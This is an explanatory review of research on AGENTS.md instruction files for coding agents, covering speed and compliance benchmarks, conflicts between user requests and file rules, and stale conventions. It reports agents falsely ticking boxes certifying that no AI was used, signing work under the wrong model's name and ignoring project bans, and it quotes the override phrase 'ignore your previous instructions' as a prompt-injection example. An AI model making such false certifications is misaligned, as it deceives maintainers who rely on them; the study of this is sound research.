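In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the files made a coding agent faster. They had Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, redo 124 merged pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each change was small, with at most 100 lines in at most five files. With the file, the median time per task fell from 98.6 seconds to 70.3 (28.6%), and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 16.6%. The researchers didn't test whether the code worked, but they looked over 50 of the tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

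Lulla and colleagues suspect that the files spared the agent some exploring, which is hard to reconcile with the extra steps and costs on CTXBENCH. The results may differ partly because of what was measured, since the agent in their study finished sooner even though the median amount of text the model read rose slightly. Their tasks were also smaller, and they used only files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project.

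The content of the files probably matters too. A section on testing can make an agent run more tests, as it seems to have done for GPT-5.2, but a warning that tests are slow can make it run fewer. The opshin project's AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without this file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks or fewer, so the warning is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

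The largest reported gain comes from Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026) reports that an agent passed 53% of Vercel's Next.js 16 tests without documentation and 100% with an AGENTS.md containing an index of the documentation. The tests covered features too new to appear in the models' training data. The index was only 8 KB, and the agent could open the pages it listed.

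Vercel had expected better results from a skill, a package of instructions and documentation that an agent opens when it decides it needs to. In 56% of cases the agent did not open the skill, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Explicitly instructing the agent to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. Much of the benefit of the AGENTS.md file may therefore come from its loading automatically, since the agent doesn't have to decide to open it.

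These figures are Vercel's own, and the company has an interest in the result. In March 2026, Next.js began including an AGENTS.md in new projects by default and cited this test as the reason (Next.js, 2026). The post also doesn't give the number of tasks, though all its pass rates are consistent with 19. Next.js' later table, *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 21 tasks and 12 combinations of model and harness. All 12 solved more tasks with the file, from two more for GPT-5.4 to seven more for Sonnet 4.6. A note under the table describes the increases as "additional" passes, so Vercel may have left out tasks that an agent solved only without the file.

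Even with these reservations, a large gain is believable here. The text that Next.js adds to the file includes the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", and the tests depended on what had changed. An agent that had never seen the new features could not reliably guess them. In CTXBENCH, by contrast, the agent had the project's documentation and a detailed description of the task, so the file had little to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the documentation, generated files helped there too.

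So the results are compatible. An instruction file raises the pass rate when the tests depend on something the agent would otherwise miss. It can make the work faster or slower, depending on what it tells the agent to do. But most of a developer's preferences don't affect whether tests pass, so pass rates can't settle whether a file helps convey them.

### How SWE-CC turns policies into checks

Django, a Python web framework, asks contributors to write `assertIs(x, True)` in their tests instead of `assertTrue(x)`, which also passes for other values that Python treats as true. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug in Django but used `assertTrue` in its own test. Because the fix passed the whole test suite, it counts as a complete success by the usual measure.

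Their benchmark, SWE-CC, measures compliance with a project's published policies separately from whether the code works. It uses 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent also has to commit its changes and write the text of a pull request. Dang and colleagues built the checks as follows:

1. They collected each project's documentation for contributors, along with its pull request template and any instruction files. Only three of the 12 projects had an instruction file that yielded policies, so most of the policies come from pages written for people.
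2. Claude Opus 5 divided these texts into single obligations, each with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, *if* the contributor makes a commit to SymPy, a mathematics library, *then* the first line of its message must have at most 71 characters. This gave 1,759 policies.
3. The model removed policies that a program couldn't check, policies about things outside a contributor's control, and mere recommendations, which left 823.
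4. For each remaining policy, the model wrote a short program. The program first finds everything the policy applies to, such as each commit the agent made, and then judges whether each item satisfies it. If it finds nothing, the policy counts as not applicable and not as satisfied.
5. The researchers tried each program on made-up cases, normally one that satisfied the policy, one that broke it and one to which it didn't apply.
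6. Two people with software engineering experience independently reviewed 150 of the programs. They agreed on 94% of their verdicts, and their reviews suggest that about 87% of all 823 programs check their policy correctly.

Some policies are hard to check with a program. Django's policy is to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense and end it with a full stop, whereas most projects prefer the imperative without a full stop. Dang and colleagues' program accepts a verb if it ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made" and "wrote". Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 real commits by agents.

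An agent couldn't satisfy all these projects with the same default behavior, because some of their policies conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

### How often correct patches break the rules

Dang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In half of the 8,000 runs, the agent received a link to the project's documentation, and in the other half it had one local file containing all the policies. In both cases, the agent was told to read the material.

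Agents given only the link broke 43.1% of the applicable policies on average. Putting the policies in one file raised compliance by 8.75 percentage points, to about 66%. The share of bugs fixed barely changed, from about 83% to 82%, so a benchmark that scored only whether the code worked would have shown no benefit from the file.

Even in runs that fixed the bug, the agent broke an average of 7.7 policies with the link and 6.6 with the file, out of an average of 22.6 that applied. (The 7.7 is 34% of 22.6, not 43%, mainly because the programs lacked the evidence to judge about one in six applicable policies.) About half of these violations were in how the agent worked, such as not running the test suite before committing, so a reviewer who saw only the finished patch would miss them.

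The runs with a link come close to a test without rules, because agents retrieved policy text in only 12.6% of them. In most of these runs the agent never tried to retrieve it, and more than half of the attempts failed. Agents opened the local file in 91.6% of runs, but the rate varied by model. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna always opened it, and its compliance rose by 15.8 points. Kimi K2.5 opened it in only 42.6% of runs, and its compliance rose by 1 point. A harness that loads an instruction file automatically doesn't rely on the agent to open it, so SWE-CC may understate the effect of such a file.

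The benefit also depended heavily on the kind of policy. These are the average compliance rates in OpenHands, without a small category of specialised changes that rarely applied:

| Kind of policy | Link to documentation | Policies in one file |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and version control | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
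| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |

The file helped most with commit messages, where projects make arbitrary choices that an agent is unlikely to guess. It made almost no difference to programming style, probably because models already write in the usual style, as Dang and colleagues suggest. As with the new Next.js features, the gain was largest where the agent lacked information.

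Policies on AI-assisted contributions had the lowest compliance. Most agents failed to disclose that an AI had done the work, even when the file required it. These policies applied in nearly every run, and by the paper's counts they account for about 39% of all violations in the runs with a link. Without them, agents would have broken about 33% of applicable policies instead of 43%. Some of these failures are hard to blame on the agent, because 18 of the 823 policies concern a human contributor. For instance, a policy may require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't truthfully do.

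A compliance rate can also be higher when an agent does less. In Dang and colleagues' example, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggers six policies and satisfies them all. A full submission with a description and release notes triggers 24 and satisfies 23, so it scores lower. This effect doesn't explain the benefit of the file, because agents given the file triggered slightly more policies than agents given the link.

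The programs are a further source of error, because 529 of the 823 only approximate their policy. When Dang and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 294 exact ones, compliance rates changed by at most 4.7 points, and the file's benefit was larger. All the tasks were bug fixes, so 304 policies never applied, including most of those on retiring old features.

SWE-CC comes closer than any pass rate to measuring whether the work suits the developers, but it relies on what they published. It gives a missing full stop in a commit message the same weight as a missing test, though a maintainer might overlook the first and reject a patch for the second. The two reviewers who checked the programs didn't maintain any of the 12 projects. The other experiments didn't involve asking a project's developers which version of the work they would rather have, either.

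## When the request conflicts with the instruction file

Most experiments on instruction files use requests that don't conflict with the rules. An agent asked to fix a bug in Django, for example, can do so and still follow the project's policy on `assertTrue`. In ordinary work, people also ask for things that a rule forbids. A developer on the refund project might type "add a refund endpoint and skip the tests" when the instruction file contains the line "Run `make test` before you finish", and the agent can't follow both.

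### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train language models to give some inputs more authority than others, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described this training in 2024. They gave a model examples in which lower-ranked text contradicted higher-ranked instructions, so that it would learn to ignore the lower-ranked text. They also included examples in which the two agreed, so that it would still follow harmless instructions. Xu and Wu explain that the purpose is to protect against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text such as "ignore your previous instructions".

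OpenAI publishes its own ranking in a document about how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can change in a conversation.
2. **System:** other rules and messages from OpenAI.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the application.
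5. **Guideline:** OpenAI's defaults, which the context alone can override.
6. **No authority:** tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

"Developer" has a special meaning here. A programmer who types a request into Codex is a user.

When two instructions conflict, the model should drop the one with less authority. If both have the same authority, the later message overrides the earlier one. The model should also disregard an instruction that appears to be a mistake. These rules come from the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI has updated it at least twice since then, and the *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ranking, though both updates included unspecified small edits.

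An instruction file's place in this ranking depends on how it reaches the model. Xu and Wu report that Claude Code and Codex both put the user-level file and the project file into a user message ahead of the request. Under OpenAI's rules, this gives the file the same rank as the request, and if the two directly contradict each other, the model should follow the request because it comes later. This is true no matter who wrote the line, so a rule from the company's head of security ranks the same as one the user added last night.

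An agent can also open an instruction file that the harness didn't load, like the payments file in OpenAI's example. That text is tool output, which has no authority of its own, but OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that users may give it some authority. Someone who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. The agent should still consider where the text came from, and trust an AGENTS.md in the current folder more than a stray text file in the user's downloads. But if the file's authority comes from the user, it's hard to see how the file could override that user's request.

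(Read strictly, the *Model Spec* also denies authority to text inside XML, and Codex wraps its instruction files in an INSTRUCTIONS tag. OpenAI plainly doesn't want Codex to ignore them.)

According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code introduces the instruction files with a sentence telling the model that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. "Default behavior" presumably means Claude's habits, not the user's request, but a model could take the sentence as a reason to follow the file over the request.

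### Published precedence rules

The simplest published rule comes from a guide to AGENTS.md hosted by Mintlify, a documentation company: "User chat prompts always override instructions in AGENTS.md." When two files conflict, the nearest one takes precedence, which is also the rule on the AGENTS.md website.

Codex also favours nearer files, according to OpenAI, "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Under the same preference in OpenAI's *Customization*, a team's rules should override a developer's user-level file. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads it instead of the AGENTS.md beside it, so this override doesn't depend on the model.

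Claude Code has no fixed order of precedence between user-level rules and project rules. Anthropic tells users that when the two conflict, "neither set overrides the other" and Claude "may follow either one". In September 2025 Anthropic still told users that files higher in its hierarchy "take precedence". The newer, weaker claim is probably more accurate.

A company can add a managed instruction file to every employee's machine, and the setting that excludes other instruction files doesn't work on it. This file loads first, so the company's rules would be the weakest if later text took priority. Anthropic describes even this file as guidance and advises companies to use the program's settings for rules they need to enforce, because those apply whatever the model does.

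Position in the prompt doesn't settle conflicts in practice either. Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user-level file about which source to trust when a project's documentation and code disagree. Agents mostly followed it, even though it was more general than the lines in the project file and came before them.

### Four kinds of conflict

The refund project's developer might write, "Add a refund endpoint. Skip `make test` this time because the test database is down." This exception is deliberate, since the developer names the rule, gives a reason and limits the change to this session. The agent should do as asked, say in its reply that it hasn't run the tests, and leave the `make test` instruction in the file for future sessions.

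Suppose the team has now written down its dislike of new dependencies, as "Do not add dependencies". Six months later, a developer asks for a refund endpoint that uses a particular library to format the amounts. They may have decided that this library was worth an exception, forgotten the rule, or joined last week and never read it. The request would look the same in each case. If the developer forgot, installing the library follows their words but not what they would have wanted after a reminder.

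A third conflict concerns rules that the user has no power to change. The company requires a second person to approve every change to payment code, and its IT department has put this rule in the managed file. The developer types, "Add a refund endpoint and merge it into the main branch." Checking that the developer remembers the rule would resolve the conflict over the library, but it isn't enough here, because the developer lacks the authority to waive the rule.

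Two instruction files can also disagree about something the request doesn't mention. The developer's user-level file has the line "Run only the tests for the files you changed", because another of their projects has a very slow test suite. The refund project's file calls for `make test`, which runs everything. The agent should follow the project's rule, because the team wrote it with this project's tests in mind. But the agent shouldn't prefer the project file every time. If the developer wants explanations in Spanish and the team's file calls for English, the agent could reply in Spanish, since only the developer reads the replies, and write commit messages in English for the whole team.

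The agent often can't tell which kind of conflict it is facing. A request to "skip the tests" might be an exception, an oversight or a breach of company policy, depending on who wrote the rule and what the developer remembers. For a shared file, the agent can at least check Git's history to see who last changed the line and when. If the developer mentions the rule in the request, the agent also knows they haven't forgotten it.

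### Should the latest and most specific word win?

The case for always following the request has four premises:

1. The agent should do what the user wants now.
2. The request is better evidence of this than a rule from an earlier date.
3. The request is more specific than the rule, so its author was thinking about this case.
4. The user is entitled to set the rule aside.

People sometimes write rules to restrain themselves later. A developer who writes "Run `make test` even if I say I'm in a hurry" has foreseen the hurried request and decided in advance that the tests should still run. But people can change their minds, and few developers would put up with a tool that refused to obey them because of a note they wrote last month. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to remind the developer of the rule once and then accept the answer.

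The second premise assumes that the user had the rule in mind. Someone who has never opened the instruction file can't be deliberately making an exception to it, so their request is poor evidence that they want one. A defender of the argument can reply that the agent only has to mention the rule. If the user then repeats the request, they have made an informed decision, and the request should override the rule. This is a good reply when the user is at the keyboard, but it doesn't help an agent that works overnight, when the user isn't there to respond.

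The problem with the third premise is that two instructions can each be more specific in a different way. Suppose the file forbids logging bank details, and the developer asks the agent to log the payment provider's whole response while they debug refunds. The request is more specific about when to log, and the rule is more specific about which data. Often the agent can satisfy both, here by logging the response without the bank details. It can also satisfy both in the many cases where the request doesn't mention the rule. "Add a refund endpoint" is very specific about the task, but it doesn't ask the agent to skip the tests. If the developer needs the bank details in the log, though, comparing specificity won't show which instruction to follow.

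The company's approval rule is a counterexample to the fourth premise. The employee isn't entitled to merge the change, even though they may be to blame for the consequences if the agent merges it for them. A defender of the premise might compare the agent to a text editor, which saves whatever the employee types, but an agent that can merge code does much more than a text editor.

The argument therefore works well when the user deliberately makes an exception to a rule they have the authority to waive. It is weaker when the user may have forgotten the rule, and it fails when someone else has authority over the rule.

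### Later, narrower and higher rules in law

Lawyers have long had to decide between conflicting rules, and have three traditional maxims for doing so.

| Maxim | Meaning | Counterpart for coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| *Lex posterior* | A later law prevails over an earlier one | The request wins over the file |
| *Lex specialis* | A specific law prevails over a general one | The file nearest to the code wins |
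| *Lex superior* | A higher law prevails over a lower one | OpenAI's levels of authority |

The maxims can conflict. Lawyers generally put the higher law first, so a new local regulation can't override the constitution. They also generally assume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in place. By that standard, a request to "keep this quick" shouldn't cancel a specific rule about running the tests.

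OpenAI's approach is similar. It considers the rank of each instruction's source first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, summarises the order within a rank: explicit instructions override implicit ones, then later instructions override earlier ones. "We need this live before lunch" only implies that the agent should skip the tests, so an explicit rule to run them would stand. "Skip the tests" would override that rule because it is also explicit and comes later.

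The comparison has limits. Lawyers can usually presume that a legislature knew the existing law when it passed a new one, whereas a developer may not know what is in a 300-line instruction file. An agent can also often ask the user what they meant, which a court can't do with a legislature, so it doesn't always need a rule for choosing between the request and the file.

### When to ask and when to report

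OpenAI's advice on instructions in tool output is a useful starting point for other conflicts. The model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intends. It should ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid trivial questions.

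One way to decide is to compare costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *c* the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and *q* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × c > q

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer forgot the rule about dependencies, and that removing the library later would take ten minutes. Guessing would then lose three minutes on average. Interrupting someone who has moved on to other work could easily waste more time than that, so the agent should install the library and report that it did. If the library would start handling real customers' bank details as soon as the agent finished, a wrong guess might take days to fix, much longer than asking a question. The agent can't calculate these numbers precisely, but it can usually tell whether a step is easy to undo.

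Reporting the conflict takes so little effort that an agent should nearly always do it. A useful report names the rule, the file and what the agent did, such as "AGENTS.md rules out new dependencies. I added this one because you asked for it by name." The developer can then reverse the choice. An agent that has already merged the code or sent something to a customer should have asked first, even if it reports the conflict afterward.

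When nobody is available to answer, the agent can do the part of the work that every instruction allows. In the approval case, it could write the refund endpoint on a separate branch, run the tests, and leave the merge for someone with permission.

### RepoComplianceBench

Open-source projects offer a real example of rules that the user may have no authority to waive. Many maintainers receive more AI-written contributions than they can review, and some have set rules for them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents follow these rules in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. Tsuchida and colleagues cite this test for their statement that no model obeyed a ban.

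Yang and colleagues collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and used four kinds in their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench:

- **Bans** on AI-generated contributions.
- **Disclosure rules**, which require contributors to state that they used AI.
- **Verification rules**, which require them to run certain checks before submitting.
- **Handoff rules**, which reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request.

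To find tasks, the researchers scanned about 16,200 recently closed issues. They kept simple bugs in projects where the relevant rule existed before the fix, and removed the real solution from each project's history. The final set had 106 issues from 49 repositories. The four agents were DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

Each agent received an issue to fix and had to produce commits and a pull request description. In the first condition, it worked in the unmodified project. In the second, the researchers added a sentence to AGENTS.md reminding the agent to comply with the project's AI contribution policy. In the third, they added the exact rule. For Claude Code, a one-line CLAUDE.md imported AGENTS.md. If an agent broke a rule in the first condition, the researchers sent it one message in the same session, naming the rule and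 asking it to correct its submission.

An agent counted as complying with a ban only if it declined to contribute and gave the ban as its reason, so giving up on a hard bug didn't count. A disclosure had to correctly name the company that made the model. An agent met a verification requirement if it ran at least one required check, even if the check failed. A program recorded the facts it could observe directly, and a language model judged the rest, citing evidence from the run. The table gives the number of compliant runs out of those the researchers could score.

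| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, project as it stood | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Ban, general reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
| Ban, exact rule | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |
| Ban, corrected after feedback | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 |
| Disclosure, project as it stood | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| Disclosure, general reminder | 4/29 | 9/29 | 18/30 | 11/30 |
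| Disclosure, exact rule | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| Disclosure, corrected after feedback | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 |
| Verification, project as it stood | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| Verification, general reminder | 12/25 | 2/25 | 21/25 | 12/26 |
| Verification, exact rule | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| Verification, corrected after feedback | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 |
| Handoff, project as it stood | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |
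| Handoff, corrected after feedback | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

The feedback rows cover only runs in which the agent had already broken the rule.

No agent declined to contribute to a project with a ban when the project was left unmodified. In most cases the agent probably didn't know about the ban, and so wasn't choosing the request over it. Across all four kinds of rule, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding projects where the harness loaded the rule automatically.

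The condition with the exact rule tests the conflict better because the harness loaded the ban with the rest of the instruction file. Even then, the agents declined in only 3 of 116 runs, all with GPT-5.5. Zhu and colleagues' agents always followed a rule in the same kind of file, but that rule only changed how they built an endpoint. Obeying the ban would have meant not doing the task.

A preference for the latest instruction explains the feedback results less well. The message asking the agent to withdraw its contribution came last and was about this exact submission, so both recency and specificity favoured withdrawal, but the agents withdrew in only 13 of 117 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents readily add a step to finished work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards them for completing tasks and never for stopping. The results fit this explanation, but they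 didn't test it. The agents might also have thought the user would still decide whether to submit, since the benchmark had them prepare a pull request in a sandbox rather than open one on GitHub.

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused under any condition, but their table contradicts this. They also argue that more capable models resist withdrawal more strongly, based largely on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in none of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in two. That difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that declined after seeing the exact ban beforehand.

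Disclosure improved much more. With the exact rule in AGENTS.md, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs, up from 37%, and GPT-5.5 in 76%, up from 40%. DeepSeek didn't improve until it received feedback. GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company, so even after feedback it complied in only 55% of cases, including the runs that had needed no feedback. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. In other runs, agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI.

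Neither the reminder nor the exact rule clearly increased verification. Without any help, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in one of 25. These figures mostly reflect the agents' habits, because the agents seldom read the rules. Feedback led GPT-5.3-Codex to run the checks in all 27 cases where it had not run them. It was evidently able to run them, but the line in AGENTS.md had not led it to do so.

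The handoff results are in the same direction as those for bans, but the samples are too small for a reliable estimate. Even a result of zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of about a third. All the tasks were simple bug fixes, and the four agents may not represent newer models.

RepoComplianceBench is also an indirect test of conflicts between a request and a file, because its requests never mentioned the rules. None came from a developer who wrote, "I know about the ban, prepare it anyway." As Voria and colleagues point out, the benchmark covers AI contribution policies and not the wider guidance in instruction files. McMillan tested a contradiction between two files, and OctoBench's overall compliance rates don't show how often agents comply when a request contradicts a rule. IH-Benchmark (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026) tests conflicts between system instructions, user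 messages and tool output, according to the blog post *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026), but a request and an automatically loaded instruction file normally have the same rank.

A more direct experiment would keep the rule fixed and vary the request. Every agent's instruction file would contain "Run `make test` before you finish". One group of agents could receive "skip the tests", another "skip the tests this time because the database is down", and a third "we need this before lunch". The results would help show whether agents skip the tests only when told to, or also when they guess that a hurried developer would want them to.

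### Whose intent the agent should serve

In the ban cases, the user wants a bug fixed and the maintainers don't want a patch written by AI. One view is that the agent should serve the user, who chose to contribute and is responsible for the contribution. The maintainers can reject the pull request, and few people want a tool that polices them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* supports part of this view by forbidding models from enforcing laws or morality on their own initiative.

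However, what the agent does for the user can also affect the maintainers. When it ticks a box to certify that nobody used AI, it makes a false statement to people who rely on the answer. OpenAI also asks its models to consider third parties' preferences, and compares the model to a "conscientious employee" who may object but respects the user's final decision. Such an employee would skip the tests if the person in charge of the project asked, but wouldn't lie to another organisation.

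Much of the disagreement disappears once the agent separates what the user controls from what others control. An open-source licence lets people change their own copy of the software, with or without AI, while the maintainers decide what enters the project. An agent that learns of a ban could therefore fix the user's copy, explain the ban, and not open a pull request. RepoComplianceBench can't give partial credit for this kind of behaviour. If an agent prepared the pull request but clearly warned the user not to submit it, the benchmark would record a violation, just as it would without the warning.

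This approach still depends on knowing who the user is. The maintainer who wrote the ban can make an exception to it, and their request may look identical to a stranger's. The agent can ask, but usually can't verify the answer. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans outside the agent, through a required human review or an automatic check that blocks the merge. That would be sensible even if agents became better at refusing, because the hosting service has a list of who may merge changes, which the model usually lacks.

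## When the instruction file and the code disagree

A user asks a coding agent to "add a refund endpoint" without saying how the code should output messages. The project's instruction file has the line "Use print() for messages", but every module the agent opens uses logging. The agent has to pick one, and neither source shows that the other is out of date.

### How lines go stale, and how often

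A line in an instruction file usually goes out of date because someone changes the code and forgets to update the file. In 2026 Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. Xu and Wu found that for the next 13 days, a skill file in the repository still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and contained an instruction to avoid React 19 patterns. In the Codex repository, someone deleted a document, and for the next 24 days an AGENTS.md file still contained an instruction to update it. The maintainers eventually corrected both files.

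Some developers generate the instruction file with a command such as `/init` and never review it, which *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls "Init Fossilization".

Xu and Wu cite two figures for how common this is. One comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which searched 441 private repositories at 27 companies and found AI configuration files in only 217. Developers committed 73.8% of these files once and never changed them. The count includes tool settings, agent definitions and packaged commands as well as instruction files. The data run from January 2025 to February 2026, so developers had only weeks to change a file added near the end.

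An instruction file that has never been updated may be new rather than outdated. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had a single commit, but also that two-thirds of the files were less than six months old. An old, unchanged file may also still be correct, since an instruction like "Run `make test` before you finish" can apply for years.

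The other figure is closer to a measure of staleness. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, took DOCER, a program for checking README files and wikis, and ran it unmodified on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts everything in the instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file, constant or other piece of code.
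2. It searches for each name in the code as it stood when the instruction file was first committed.
3. It searches again in the current code. A name that was there before and has since disappeared counts as stale.

DOCER flagged at least one stale name in 82 repositories, or 23.0%. One of these names was `runDAGs`, a function that disappeared from a workflow program, apparently because someone renamed it while rewriting the interface. But DOCER flagged only 230 of the 18,048 names it had found in the original code (1.27%), and the typical affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that 32 were actually stale. DOCER also misses names that developers added to the file later, so the 23.0% could be too high or too low. Treude and Baltes treat it as a sign that the method works, not as a precise rate.

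*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) followed individual claims through each project's history and found 44,732 mentions of a folder or file that existed when the developer wrote the line. Over a median of 1.7 months, 1,151 of these (2.6%) went stale. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale ones, most often in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, typically 59 days after the path had disappeared.

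None of these checks would catch the refund project's stale line, "Use print() for messages," because print() is still part of Python and the line refers to no missing path. The line is wrong because the team changed its practice, which a search for missing names can't detect. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often conventions go stale.

### Rules that the code never followed

The nearest evidence on conventions is Ghimire and Damian's check of 184 dependency rules, which restrict what one part of a program may import from other parts or from outside libraries. Their program flagged 51 rules that the code already broke on the day they were written, and only four that the code broke later. The researchers reviewed the 51 and confirmed 33; most of the others had exceptions or conditions that the program had missed. In 26 of the 33, all the offending code was older than the project's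 first instruction file.

In those projects, someone had written a rule that the code did not yet follow, often because the team was replacing a library. One file told agents not to import Material UI, a collection of ready-made interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 such imports when that line was written and 74 at the end of the study. Most files contained nothing like this to show that the rule was still a goal.

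The gap between 51 and four would probably be smaller over a longer period. The study observed each file for a median of only 67 days, which left little time for code to break a rule it had once followed. A ban on an import is also more likely to express an aim than a line such as "We use print for progress messages". Even so, many disagreements exist because the file sets a rule that the code does not follow yet, and an agent that always treats the file as outdated will get those wrong.

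### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the experiment that Xu and Wu build on. They gave agents a workspace with ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, and existing modules that broke either four or all ten of them. One rule required amounts of money in whole cents, but the existing code used floating-point division. The agents then wrote a series of new functions, receiving each task only after finishing the previous one so that they couldn't write all the functions from a single template.

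The agents followed the written standard on every contested choice in all 39 trials. The trials covered three models in one harness and a fourth setup in another.

The written rules were also good practice, so the agents might have been writing sensible code rather than following the rules. In some trials, Mohammadi and colleagues therefore made the standard require the worse practice and the code show the better one. The agents still followed the standard. They divided money into floating-point amounts and recorded times without a time zone, although the neighboring modules did neither.

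A further test measured what a bad standard costs. It had three conditions with ten trials each:

| What the agent had | Choices made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the good code | 100% |
| The good code and no standard | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it. That follows from their results for a file like theirs, in which every contested rule was wrong. But a real file may have one outdated line among twenty good ones, and deleting the file would lose the good ones too.

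Even with no standard to mislead them, the agents followed the good code in only 33% of their choices. That is surprisingly low, since agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment matched unanimous existing code almost every time. This may be largely because Zhu and colleagues told their agents to follow the existing conventions, and the existing endpoints closely resembled the requested one. Removing a stale line from the instruction file stops it from doing harm, but agents may still not follow the existing code.

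### Forty projects with a stale file

Xu and Wu's October 2026 experiment used newer models and also recorded whether the agents noticed the conflict. Xu and Wu wrote 40 small Python projects of three to eight modules each. Every project had passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature meant choosing between two conventions four or five times. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file asked for the other.

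There were 16 kinds of choice, including how to report messages, store money and signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions. For example, some projects had print in the instruction file and logging in the code, and others had the reverse, so an agent that always preferred logging would match the file about as often as the code. The feature requests described only what the software should do.

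Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice without changes and twice with one sentence added to the user-level file, for a total of 320 runs. The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a project's documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply.

A script classified the choices in the new code. A separate model, Opus 5.5, judged whether the agent had mentioned a conflict in each final reply, and was not told which condition the reply came from. After each run, Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests and ran them along with hidden tests for the new feature.

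| | Claude Code, as it stood | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex, as it stood | Codex, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

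Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Codex (93.9%) followed the file more often than Claude Code (86.4%).

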